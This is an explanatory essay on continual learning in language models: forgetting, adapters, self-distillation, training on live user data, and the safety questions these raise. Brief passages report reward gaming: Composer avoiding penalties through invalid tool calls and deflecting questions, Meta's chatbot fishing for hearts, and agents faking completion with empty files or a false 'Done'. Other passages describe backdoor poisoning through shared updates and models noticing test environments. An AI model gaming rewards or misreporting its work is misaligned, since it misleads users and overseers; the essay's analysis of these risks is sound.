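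Some of GEPA's failures come from the way the study used it. The model carried a single set of instructions from one stage to the next, so advice about biology could displace advice about finance. An agent with a separate file for each subject would avoid this problem. The study also found that a playbook helped an agent with tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depends on the agent's earlier actions. On chains of three steps, the playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%.

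Another result is harder to attribute to the experiment's setup. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each stock would rise over the next 30 days. Each report contains only weak evidence, so a learner has to combine evidence from many of them. After several years of reports, self-distillation raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to about 62%. The methods that rewrite instructions got worse on later years, and GEPA mostly produced generic advice for financial analysts. The bookkeeper's ability to spot an odd invoice may also depend on combining weak evidence, and Patel makes a similar point about physical skills with the saxophone analogy. A larger model that reasons before it answers might still find and write down patterns that an 8-billion-weight model could not.

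The value of notes seems to depend on the model that uses them. Anthropic reports that saving notes to files improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with several memory systems and found that the models differed widely in how they used the same memory. Old results for a memory system may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work with a new model.

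Newer tests cover more kinds of work. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the AgentCL benchmark uses controlled sequences of coding, research and language tasks to check whether agents can combine lessons from different tasks. The same paper runs a similar test on machine learning research, recording how earlier projects change what an agent tries first and how well it finally performs. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents do simulated office work and must pass each level before starting the next. Learning from experience remains a key difficulty.

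Asawa expects another year or two of easy improvements from notes and context, but thinks that in the long run models will have to learn by updating their weights. He would even train models from scratch to do this, with an early stage that teaches a model how to learn before it takes in most of its knowledge. His benchmark offers no evidence yet that updating weights works better, because nobody has entered a system that does it.

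## Whether weights can be updated without damaging what a model knows

Outside Asawa's benchmark, researchers have tested weight updates in many experiments. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989.

### Why a small correction spreads

Suppose a tiny network predicts the day on which a client closes its books. For an ordinary client, its output is a single weight, *w*. For the bookkeeper's client, the output is *w* + *b*, where *b* is a second weight used only when that client's name appears. Ordinary clients close on the 31st, so training on them sets *w* to 31 and leaves *b* at 0, and the network predicts the 31st for her client too. She corrects it to the 25th. The squared error is (*w* + *b* − 25)², which falls equally fast when either weight is lowered, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount. It stops at *w* = 28 and *b* =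 −3. The network now correctly predicts the 25th for her client, but it predicts the 28th instead of the 31st for everyone else.

The network could have stored both facts, since *w* = 31 and *b* = −6 would have given the right date for every client. Gradient descent did not find that solution because the new data contained only her client, so training did not penalize lowering *w*. Most weights in a language model are more like *w* than *b* because they help with many subjects at once.

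*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the damage in language models to the output embeddings, the weights that turn the network's final calculation into a score for each possible token. When a model trains on new text, every step slightly lowers the scores of tokens that don't appear in it. Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even tiny gradients produce full-sized steps if they keep the same direction. A one-line change to the algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights. Editing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to work during training. The fix applies when the new text leaves out much of the vocabulary.

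### Why networks can stop learning

A network that trains for long enough may also lose its ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that units can get stuck outputting zero. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so much that the sum is negative for every input, small changes to those weights no longer affect the error, so gradient descent stops updating them. As more units get stuck, the network has fewer left to learn with.

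Sutton's group demonstrated a severe loss of plasticity in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), using a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary gradient descent: it continually resets a few units that contribute little, giving them new random weights. This kept the network learning throughout their image experiments. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that networks made only of linear layers keep their plasticity without any remedy. But such networks can learn only linear relationships, so a useful network needs some of the nonlinearity that causes the loss of plasticity.

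Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This is plausible, because resetting idle units gives the network capacity to learn new things without overwriting useful ones. However, the image experiments measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it retained earlier ones. They also don't show whether a large language model would lose plasticity over months of small updates.

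### Rehearsing old material or changing fewer weights

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training examples in with the new ones. It would fix the tiny network, because errors on the ordinary clients would push *w* back up to 31 and *b* would make the whole correction.

Rehearsing old material with each update, known as replay, can greatly increase the amount of training. Suppose a model learns from each working day for six months, about 125 days, and each update also rehearses everything since the first day. The last update then covers 125 days of material, and all the updates together cover 7,875 days' worth, 63 times the amount of new material. Developers can rehearse a sample instead, but they have to choose it well. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that language models already go through several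 rounds of training, each with abilities worth preserving, which makes replay increasingly hard to get right.

Another approach is to change fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method Google offers its customers, freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while *B* and *A* at a typical width of 16 contain about 131,000 together. But the layer adds *BA* for every input, so a correction about one client can still change answers about other clients.

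Lin and colleagues, who worked mainly at Meta, looked for the weights that resemble *b*. They replaced one layer of a model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a handful. For each batch of new text, they scored every slot *i* as follows:

score(*i*) = (slot *i*'s share of the batch's lookups) × log[(*N* + 1) / (*Nᵢ* + 1)]

Here *N* is 1,000, the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and *Nᵢ* is the number of those batches that also used the slot. A slot that every batch uses scores zero, no matter how often it is used. The training program then changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots and left the rest of the model frozen.

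In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion weights was trained on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and tested on unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with a sparse method that changes only a few rarely used slots. The sparse method also learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. This is a large improvement over a long sequence, but the model learned only isolated facts. A skill such as spotting odd invoices may not fit into so few slots.

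Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting. Developers might therefore be able to add memory layers to existing models.

These remedies may work best together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, also tested memorization. They taught language models 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, without keeping the earlier examples. No single method preserved the early sets well. The two most helpful methods were using data to mark what an update should preserve and merging successive LoRA updates. On all three datasets, combining the two produced a larger gain than their separate gains added together.

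### Training a model on its own attempts

For skills, the choice of training signal seems to matter more than the number of weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies transcripts that a person or another model wrote. It gets a signal at every token, but many of these signals concern the writer's phrasing rather than the task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and gets only one grade for each. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that several 2025 studies found reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

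One explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and training has to raise that to 80%. The smallest such change, by the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 4 and divides the probability of every wrong answer by 4. The relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same. Training the model to copy a transcript, by contrast, pulls it toward one answer even if it already produced other good ones.

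Self-distillation tries to combine a lesson at every token with training on the model's own attempts. In the version by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the model plays two roles. The student sees only a task *x*. The teacher is nearly the same model, but it also has extra information *c* in its context, such as a worked example. The student writes an answer *y*, and training reduces

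*L* = average over *y* of [log *P*(student writes *y*, given *x*) − log *P*(teacher writes *y*, given *x* and *c*)]

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the difference in brackets splits into one term per token. Suppose *x* is a request for the monthly report and *c* is the bookkeeper's correction. For most words, the student and the teacher give similar probabilities and the term is near zero. At the date, the student might give "31" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher 0.01, which makes the term log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. Training therefore changes the date and leaves most of the wording alone. A reward would only mark the whole report as wrong, and the model would need many attempts before training picked out the faulty token. (Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with the two roles swapped in this formula, which doesn't affect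 the basic idea.)

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on three skills in sequence: chemistry questions, choosing software tools and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, each skill got worse once training on the next began. They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning and 91% when it could read the right article. On questions that used the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

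The method depends on how well the teacher uses the extra information, so it should improve as models get better at in-context learning. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion. This is one of the few results that directly support expecting better performance at larger scale, but it covers only a few sizes of one model family on one task.

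Wang and colleagues got much worse results from a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback or a correct solution. They trained models with 4 and 7 billion weights on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, SDPO had raised the score on competition mathematics from 33% to 56%, compared with 45% for reinforcement learning. After all four stages, the SDPO model's mathematics score was back to 34%, and its tool use score had fallen to 10%, from 49% before any of this training. The scores of a version whose teacher followed the student more quickly fell to nearly zero. The model trained with reinforcement learning finished above its starting level in every category.

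Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the teacher, which may favor one line of reasoning or format when others are equally good. Training then reinforces that preference at every token. If the teacher is updated to follow the student, the preference grows stronger in the next round. But their settings list a learning rate ten times higher for SDPO than for reinforcement learning, so larger steps may explain part of the difference. As partial remedies, they found that updating the teacher at intervals worked better than updating it continuously, and that averaging the weights from before and after training restored some lost abilities.

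*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that, after a single coding task, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than reinforcement learning did. A good result after one update is weak evidence about what happens after four. Self-distillation did well after three skills in Shenfeld and colleagues' work, and it was the only method that held up in all three subjects in the Qwen3-8B comparison. These results suggest that the method can work under some conditions, but nobody has established which ones.

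### Learning from each job once

Most of these experiments let the model practice each task repeatedly, but an agent doing real work normally gets one chance at each job. The usual form of reinforcement learning requires repetition because it grades each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same task.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system for this situation. The agent handles a conversation, and the system stores the record and its grade in a buffer. Meanwhile, a second chip trains a LoRA adapter on random batches from the buffer, and the agent loads the adapter without interrupting its work. Each record stays in the buffer for up to 25 or 50 updates, so the system can learn from one conversation many times. The agent learned little when records were removed too soon, and training became unstable when they were kept too long, because they came from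 an earlier version of the model.

The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow a complicated set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. It went through 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20.

| Method | Success on blocks not yet seen | Points lost on earlier blocks | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | | 27% |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28% | 8.9 | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 38% | 5.4 | 49% |
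| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61% | 4.2 | 75% |

This is unusually direct evidence that changing the weights can beat putting examples in the context. The agent learned a skill, since it did better in scenarios it had not seen and against an attacker that kept adapting. But all 100 scenarios were variations on one task, and the reported point losses cover only earlier scenarios of that kind. Fallah and colleagues don't report whether the agent got worse at anything else, such as mathematics. A larger model would probably also make better use of the examples in its context. Each conversation also came with an automatic verdict, which ordinary work may not provide.

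### Turning a document into weights

Training takes time, but an assistant may need to absorb a client's file in a moment. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce the adapter directly. The model reads a document, and the second network uses the model's internal activations to produce the matrices *A* and *B* for each layer. It was trained on 20 million documents or passages, each with five questions and answers, to produce adapters that make the model answer as it would with the document in its context. It can then produce an adapter for a new document in less than a second.

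The test model was Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. On a standard reading test, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in view. The method splits a long text into chunks and produces a block of adapter weights for each, so longer texts get larger adapters. The model could recall a four-digit number hidden in a long text almost perfectly, even at 40,000 tokens, five times the length of its context window.

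*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion weights, about 20 times larger than any model in earlier work of this kind. Given the correct earlier tokens at each step, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with an adapter for a document of up to 4,096 tokens, and 63.4% of the time without one. If mistakes were independent, the model with the adapter would get eight tokens in a row right only about 27% of the time, which isn't good enough for invoice numbers. Devine and colleagues expect the adapter to be most useful for helping the model read the document, rather than as a replacement for it.

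Generated adapters cause little forgetting because the original weights never change, and the developer can remove an adapter that creates problems. But they don't accumulate learning by themselves. Each one starts from a text that somebody has already written, so the method has many of the same limits as notes. The text can describe a skill, though. Devine and colleagues cite LatentSkill, which turned written instructions for agents into adapters for a model with 8 billion weights and did better than putting the same instructions in the model's context. *vSFT* (2026) goes further by updating an agent's adapter repeatedly as a supervisor comments on the agent's work.

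### Weights that change at different speeds

In other designs, some weights change as part of normal use. One form of test-time training gives a layer a small matrix *M* that works as a memory. For each token, the layer computes a key *k* and a value *v*, then takes one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between *Mk* and *v*:

*M* ← *M* − 2η(*Mk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

If *k* has length 1 and the step size η is ½, the layer stores the pair in a single step, making *Mk* equal to *v*. But if a later key overlaps with *k*, storing its value changes *Mk* again, just as correcting one client's date changed the others'. Such a matrix usually starts over with each new text.

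A block of weights that learns faster also forgets faster. If each update replaces a fraction ε of what a block holds, then after 50 updates a block with ε = 0.1 retains about 0.5% of its original content. A block with ε = 0.001 retains about 95%, but it learns almost nothing from any one event. This is why Nested Learning (Behrouz et al., 2025) combines blocks that update at different rates. The sleep framework from Google Research adds a step that consolidates what the fast blocks have learned into the slow ones.

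Without some such consolidation, a model can run out of room to learn. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets a model learn while the compressed file its developer ships stays exactly the same, so each weight can move only within narrow limits. Each update left room for about 82.5% as much learning as the one before. At that rate, all the updates together could never hold more than about 5.7 times as much as the first (the sum of 1 + 0.825 + 0.825² + …), and the first twelve would use 90% of that. After learning three more tasks, the model kept only 31% of its recall on the first. This constraint is unusually tight, but the results show why a few successful updates don't guarantee hundreds more.

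### How far this is from months of work

The most striking recent result is *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), in which a model with 27 billion weights edited them itself, without gradient descent. It scored 6.6 points higher on problems it had not seen, and its accuracy only rose over eight sessions. Here it is beside the other main experiments:

| Experiment | Weights in the model | Successive updates | What the model learned |
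|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | Facts |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 tasks | Skills |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 and 7 billion | 4 subjects | Skills |
| Fallah and colleagues | 8 billion | 5 blocks of 20 scenarios | One skill |
| *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* | 27 billion | 8 sessions | Problem solving |
| Devine and colleagues | 284 billion | 1 per document | Contents of documents |

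The longest sequence of updates was run on the smallest model and taught it only facts, and the largest model received one update at a time. As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published an experiment in which a frontier model spent months learning varied skills through updates to its weights and kept its other abilities.

Small losses matter over that length of time. If each of 125 daily updates destroyed 0.5% of an earlier ability and nothing restored it, about 53% would be left. To keep 95%, the average loss would have to stay below about 0.04% per update. A model that scores 80% on a 10,000-question test would then drop by about 0.03 points per update, far less than the sampling error of about 0.4 points. A developer could therefore approve every update and notice the damage only weeks later. Losses need not add up like this, because training on a new subject can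 also improve performance on an old one, as it did under reinforcement learning in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Frequent updates also make it harder to rely on earlier safety tests, as Choi warned. Transformer notes that if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates a problem of trust as well as tools, because a company must be able to detect poisoned data, trace what changed and restore an earlier version.

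A company can avoid long chains of updates by saving the new experience for its next big training run, as one of Byrnes's readers suggested. Developers already retrain frontier models on large batches of data without ruining them, so forgetting doesn't prevent them from adding lessons that many customers share. But they lack a cheap and safe way to make small, frequent updates for one workplace. A separate adapter for each client would confine any damage to that client, but it would still have to learn from a year of the bookkeeper's remarks without losing the early ones.

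*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weights may be closer than commonly assumed, and that AGI could arrive sooner if the new techniques scale and no other major obstacle appears. The experiments make this a reasonable possibility. Several methods greatly reduce forgetting, some work better together, and self-distillation improved with model size in the one test of this. But no published trend shows that larger models forget less over hundreds of varied updates, so we can't yet extrapolate. A company with a frontier model could test this privately, and outsiders might first learn of a success when it appears in a product.

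## Whether real work can serve as training data

A model that keeps learning after release needs training data, and the obvious source is the work it does for its users. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own experience, and that the amount of this experience would eventually far exceed the human data used today. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A few companies already train on their users' reactions, in one case several times a day. But millions of people want nearly the same thing from these companies' products, which makes learning from them much easier than learning from one bookkeeper and her client.

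### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on human data can become competent at many things people do, but probably can't far surpass people. They offer AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, as an example of a system that also learns by trial and error. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts with a proof checker.

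They expect agents that learn from experience to differ from the language models of 2025 in four ways. Such an agent has a continuing *stream* of experience, so it can carry information forward for months or years and pursue goals beyond one conversation. Its *actions and observations* are grounded in the world. For example, it runs code, operates a computer or controls a laboratory's robotic arm, and then observes the result. Its *rewards* are also grounded, because they measure the consequences of its actions. A cake recipe would be judged by someone who ate the cake, rather than by an expert who only read the recipe. The agent also *plans* with a world model, which it corrects when a prediction fails. For the bookkeeper's assistant, the stream might be a year of reports, and the reward might depend on whether the client sent one back. It could plan by predicting which figures the client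 would question.

An agent that pursued only one such number would be a poor assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a separate network that chooses the reward to suit the user's goal. If someone asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It would adjust that mix when the user reports how satisfied she is, so occasional human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

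Silver and Sutton's proposal is broader than training on deployment experience. A footnote allows the agent to adapt "by any means", including in its context window, so its weights don't have to change. They also wrote that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing, but the recent loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic show pretraining still improving. And AlphaProof learned in unusually good conditions, since a proof checker can immediately verify each proof and a failed proof harms nobody.

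### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has gone furthest with live users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or movement of the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In the simplified example that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it has an expected reward of

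0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting something only when *p* is above 25%. Each training update is valid only for actions that the current version chose, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. In September 2025 that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Almost all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That makes the product less distracting, but it doesn't show that the model got better at programming.

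Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the agent responded 10.3% faster.

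Live sessions appeal to Cursor because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. Even the simulated computer has to be very convincing, because the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment, as Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Still, when Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in 2026, it attributed the model's improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Live sessions may have contributed, but the company still relies heavily on simulated work to teach new abilities.

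GitHub updates its models in larger batches. It began by training its Copilot models on the interactions of Microsoft employees, and GitHub says this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two phases of training for a new model that suggests edits as people type, with live comparisons in each phase. Some of the training examples came from an older Copilot model, and a language model filtered them for quality, according to Visual Studio Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026). The developers judged each version partly by users' reactions, but the weights didn't change from hour to hour as Cursor's do.

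### What a simulator makes easy

In a simulator, a developer can start thousands of copies of a model from the same point and compare the results. If checking last month's report first raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, a developer would need about 1,600 attempts with the check and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cursor Tab receives 3,200 requests in less than a second. It would take more than 260 years to produce that many monthly reports for the bookkeeper's client. Even then, the reports wouldn't be comparable, because the client's business keeps changing and no month can be repeated.

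Results in the real world also tend to come late and have many causes. Composer usually gets feedback from its user within an hour. A mistake in a monthly report might not be found until the year-end audit, after the assistant has made thousands of other decisions, and a clean audit might only mean that the bookkeeper had been fixing the assistant's mistakes. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. That change is well under way, since agents already bring in the vast majority of Cursor's revenue, according to a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026).

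Silver and Sutton point out that waiting for real consequences may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it. This delay also matters for forecasts of transformative AI within a few years. If some important skills can be learned only from results that take a year to arrive, faster chips won't do much to speed up learning them.

A model can learn far more from a written correction than from a verdict of success or failure. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both. After each of the agent's actions, a judge model reads the user's reply and votes several times on whether the action went well, badly or neither. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first," the judge also turns it into a short hint. Self-distillation then updates the agent's weights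 so that it acts as it would if it had been given the hint. The agent adapted to the preferences of simulated users from different professions in about ten sessions, fewer than note-based methods needed. A real job can supply that much feedback. But simulated users may give clearer corrections than busy people do, and a preference is easier to learn than a skill such as spotting unusual invoices.

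A developer's training servers usually can't reach the user's computer to try something else there. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) addresses this by extracting written lessons from records of past sessions and training them into the model's weights. The developer then deploys the improved model to collect better records. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) surveyed applications involving people, such as tutoring and health coaching, and found no study that had yet let a language model choose among a fixed set of actions in a live learning loop.

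### Learning to please the user

A model that learns from users' reactions may find ways to get good reactions without doing better work. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer, its coding model, had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

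Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people need the work done. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas a programmer annoyed by the result will in effect report the problem. This works only if the user notices the problem. The bookkeeper would notice if her assistant kept asking questions and never produced a report, but she might approve a neat report with a wrong total.

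Meta ran into a version of this problem with its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for training the chatbot. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, but scored lower on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies. The predictor also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give them hearts.

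Hearts were also rare, at about one in a thousand messages. If the bookkeeper's assistant sent ten messages about each monthly report, it would get one roughly every eight years. Meta could use such a rare signal because it had a vast number of conversations.

### Tasks that can be checked and tasks that can be replayed

Patel argued in his mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a task suitable for reinforcement learning needs an automatic check and must also be "grindable," meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it from an identical starting point.

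| Task | Can a developer check the result? | Can a developer replay the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes, with tests | Yes, in identical copies |
| Buying something on a live shopping site | Yes | Only in a copy of the site |
| Writing one client's monthly report | Partly, and often late | Past reports only, without the client's reactions |
| Winning an election | Yes, after months | No |

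Patel uses the shopping site as his test case. It is easy to check whether the right item was ordered, yet in his view computer use had progressed much more slowly than programming. He thinks an underrated reason is that Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of Gmail, Slack and shopping sites, but this takes a lot of labor. (He also mentions that models see less good visual material in pretraining, and that an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context.)

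The results in computer use fit Patel's explanation better than his complaint that progress is slow. The OSWorld scores that Amodei quoted had risen more than fourfold in fifteen months. But OSWorld runs its tasks in virtual machines that the tester can reset, so the fast progress came in a form of computer use that developers can replay.

Office tasks are also harder to check than Patel implies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent can pass a simple check by creating an empty Excel file, or say "Done" without having done anything. It recommends checking the format, the contents and whether the result makes sense. Even with those checks, a request like "clean up my inbox" is hard to grade because people mean different things by it.

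Patel expects copies of common applications to become cheap once models can build them accurately, and he thinks computer use may then be solved soon. If so, we still won't learn much about the tasks in the last row of the table. In his example, no developer can rerun the 1948 Senate race in Texas to see what would have happened if Lyndon Johnson had campaigned differently. AI companies are betting that skills learned from replayable tasks will carry over to such situations, but nobody has tested this at the scale they have in mind.

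A model could also build its own simulator and practice in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system that Patel describes, could probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours of play. For each real move, it played dozens of moves in a simulation it had learned. Patel calls the same idea speculative for ordinary work, and he is right, because an assistant that misunderstood its client would build that misunderstanding into its simulator and practice on it.

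### Permission, poison and constant change

The customers with the most useful records may be the least willing to share them. On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training on sessions from individual Copilot accounts unless users opted out, but it excluded business and enterprise customers, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The excluded sessions probably contain the knowledge of particular workplaces that Patel wants models to learn.

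Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. He also expects customers to worry about becoming dependent on one supplier. An assistant with months of experience at a company would be expensive to replace, because a new one would have to learn the work from the beginning.

Sharing lessons among customers also lets a malicious customer teach harmful behavior to everyone else's assistant. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on continual learning raises the possibility of backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a particular cue. For example, a saboteur could teach a bookkeeping assistant to approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. Tests like those Cursor runs before each release would probably miss the backdoor, because the assistant would behave normally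 until it saw the phrase. Keeping each customer's updates separate would limit the damage, but then customers couldn't benefit from one another's experience.

Frequent updates leave little time for safety testing. A company that released a version every five hours would produce more than 400 in three months. It could run short automatic tests on each, but a careful study by outside experts would be out of date long before it was finished. Patel proposes that governments replace the single safety evaluation before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. These could catch gradual changes, though a dangerous change could be in use for weeks before the next inspection.

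Silver and Sutton see some safety advantages in a model that keeps learning. It could detect that its behavior was upsetting people and adjust, and its developers could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Cursor's repairs show that correcting a reward can work, at least when the problem is visible and the harm is small.

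### What separate weights would cost

A company could avoid mixing customers' data by giving each customer a separate copy of the model. The difficulty is the cost of running it. To produce the next token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use them for many customers' requests at once. Suppose reading the weights takes time *R*, the arithmetic for one request takes time *c*, and the two can overlap. With *B* requests in a batch, the time per token is roughly the larger of

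*R*/*B* and *c*

When a chip processes only a few requests at once, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use the chips efficiently, and that someone with a private copy might pay over 100 times as much per token. The two numbers are consistent because DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. A lone request doesn't have to read the rest, which reduces the extra cost from a factor of 2,400 to about 130.

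A large company with thousands of agents could fill a batch by itself and so afford its own weights, but the bookkeeper couldn't. Patel's estimate applies only if learning from a customer's work requires changing the whole model. The low-rank adapters that Google already offers avoid most of the cost because customers still share the large model. No one yet knows whether an adapter can hold what an assistant learns in a year on the job.

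Patel's more basic objection is that online learning has so far succeeded by learning the same thing from a huge number of people. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, but it has not reported results. For now, the evidence for training on real work is strongest where a lesson applies to nearly every user.

### Leaving continual learning out

Amodei has suggested that AI companies might choose not to build models that learn this way. In February 2026, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether agents could drift from their intended values as they began to learn continuously. Amodei replied that today's agents have fixed weights, so each one is in effect "the same person" wherever it works, which has made alignment easier. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was needed. Perhaps leaving it out was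 the way to make these systems safe, he said. He was skeptical of international treaties on AI in general, but thought an agreement to avoid one particular path "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival."

This would be a small sacrifice if Amodei is right that the context window can replace most learning on the job, but a large one if Patel is right that such learning is the ability models most need to do whole jobs. Competition would also make restraint difficult. Patel expects the best model to attract the most work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026, and that a company whose models learned from customers would lose four months of experience by waiting that long.

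An agreement would also have to define what it prohibits. Cursor changes Composer's weights every few hours, while other companies may train on a year of user sessions and release the result as a new model. Both methods are forms of learning from deployment. A limit on how often a company may change the weights without repeating its safety tests would allow the slower method and let assistants keep notes.

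## How much more data models need than people, and whether scale closes the difference

Cursor can train on live use because it receives hundreds of millions of requests a day. A model that learned as much from each example as a person does would need far fewer, and could perhaps learn from the work of one bookkeeper. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel estimated how much more data models need than people and concluded that larger models alone can't remove the difference.

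### Counting the words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times Patel's figure for a person, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so "close to a million fold" fits only the largest training runs.

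People and models also learn different things from their data. From two hundred million words, a person picks up a language or two and the start of a profession, while a model trained on trillions of tokens picks up most written languages and something about nearly every field. A reader commenting at the Dwarkesh Podcast site added that people are much worse than models at predicting the next token. We therefore can't use the ratio of their data to work out how much text a model would need to match one person.

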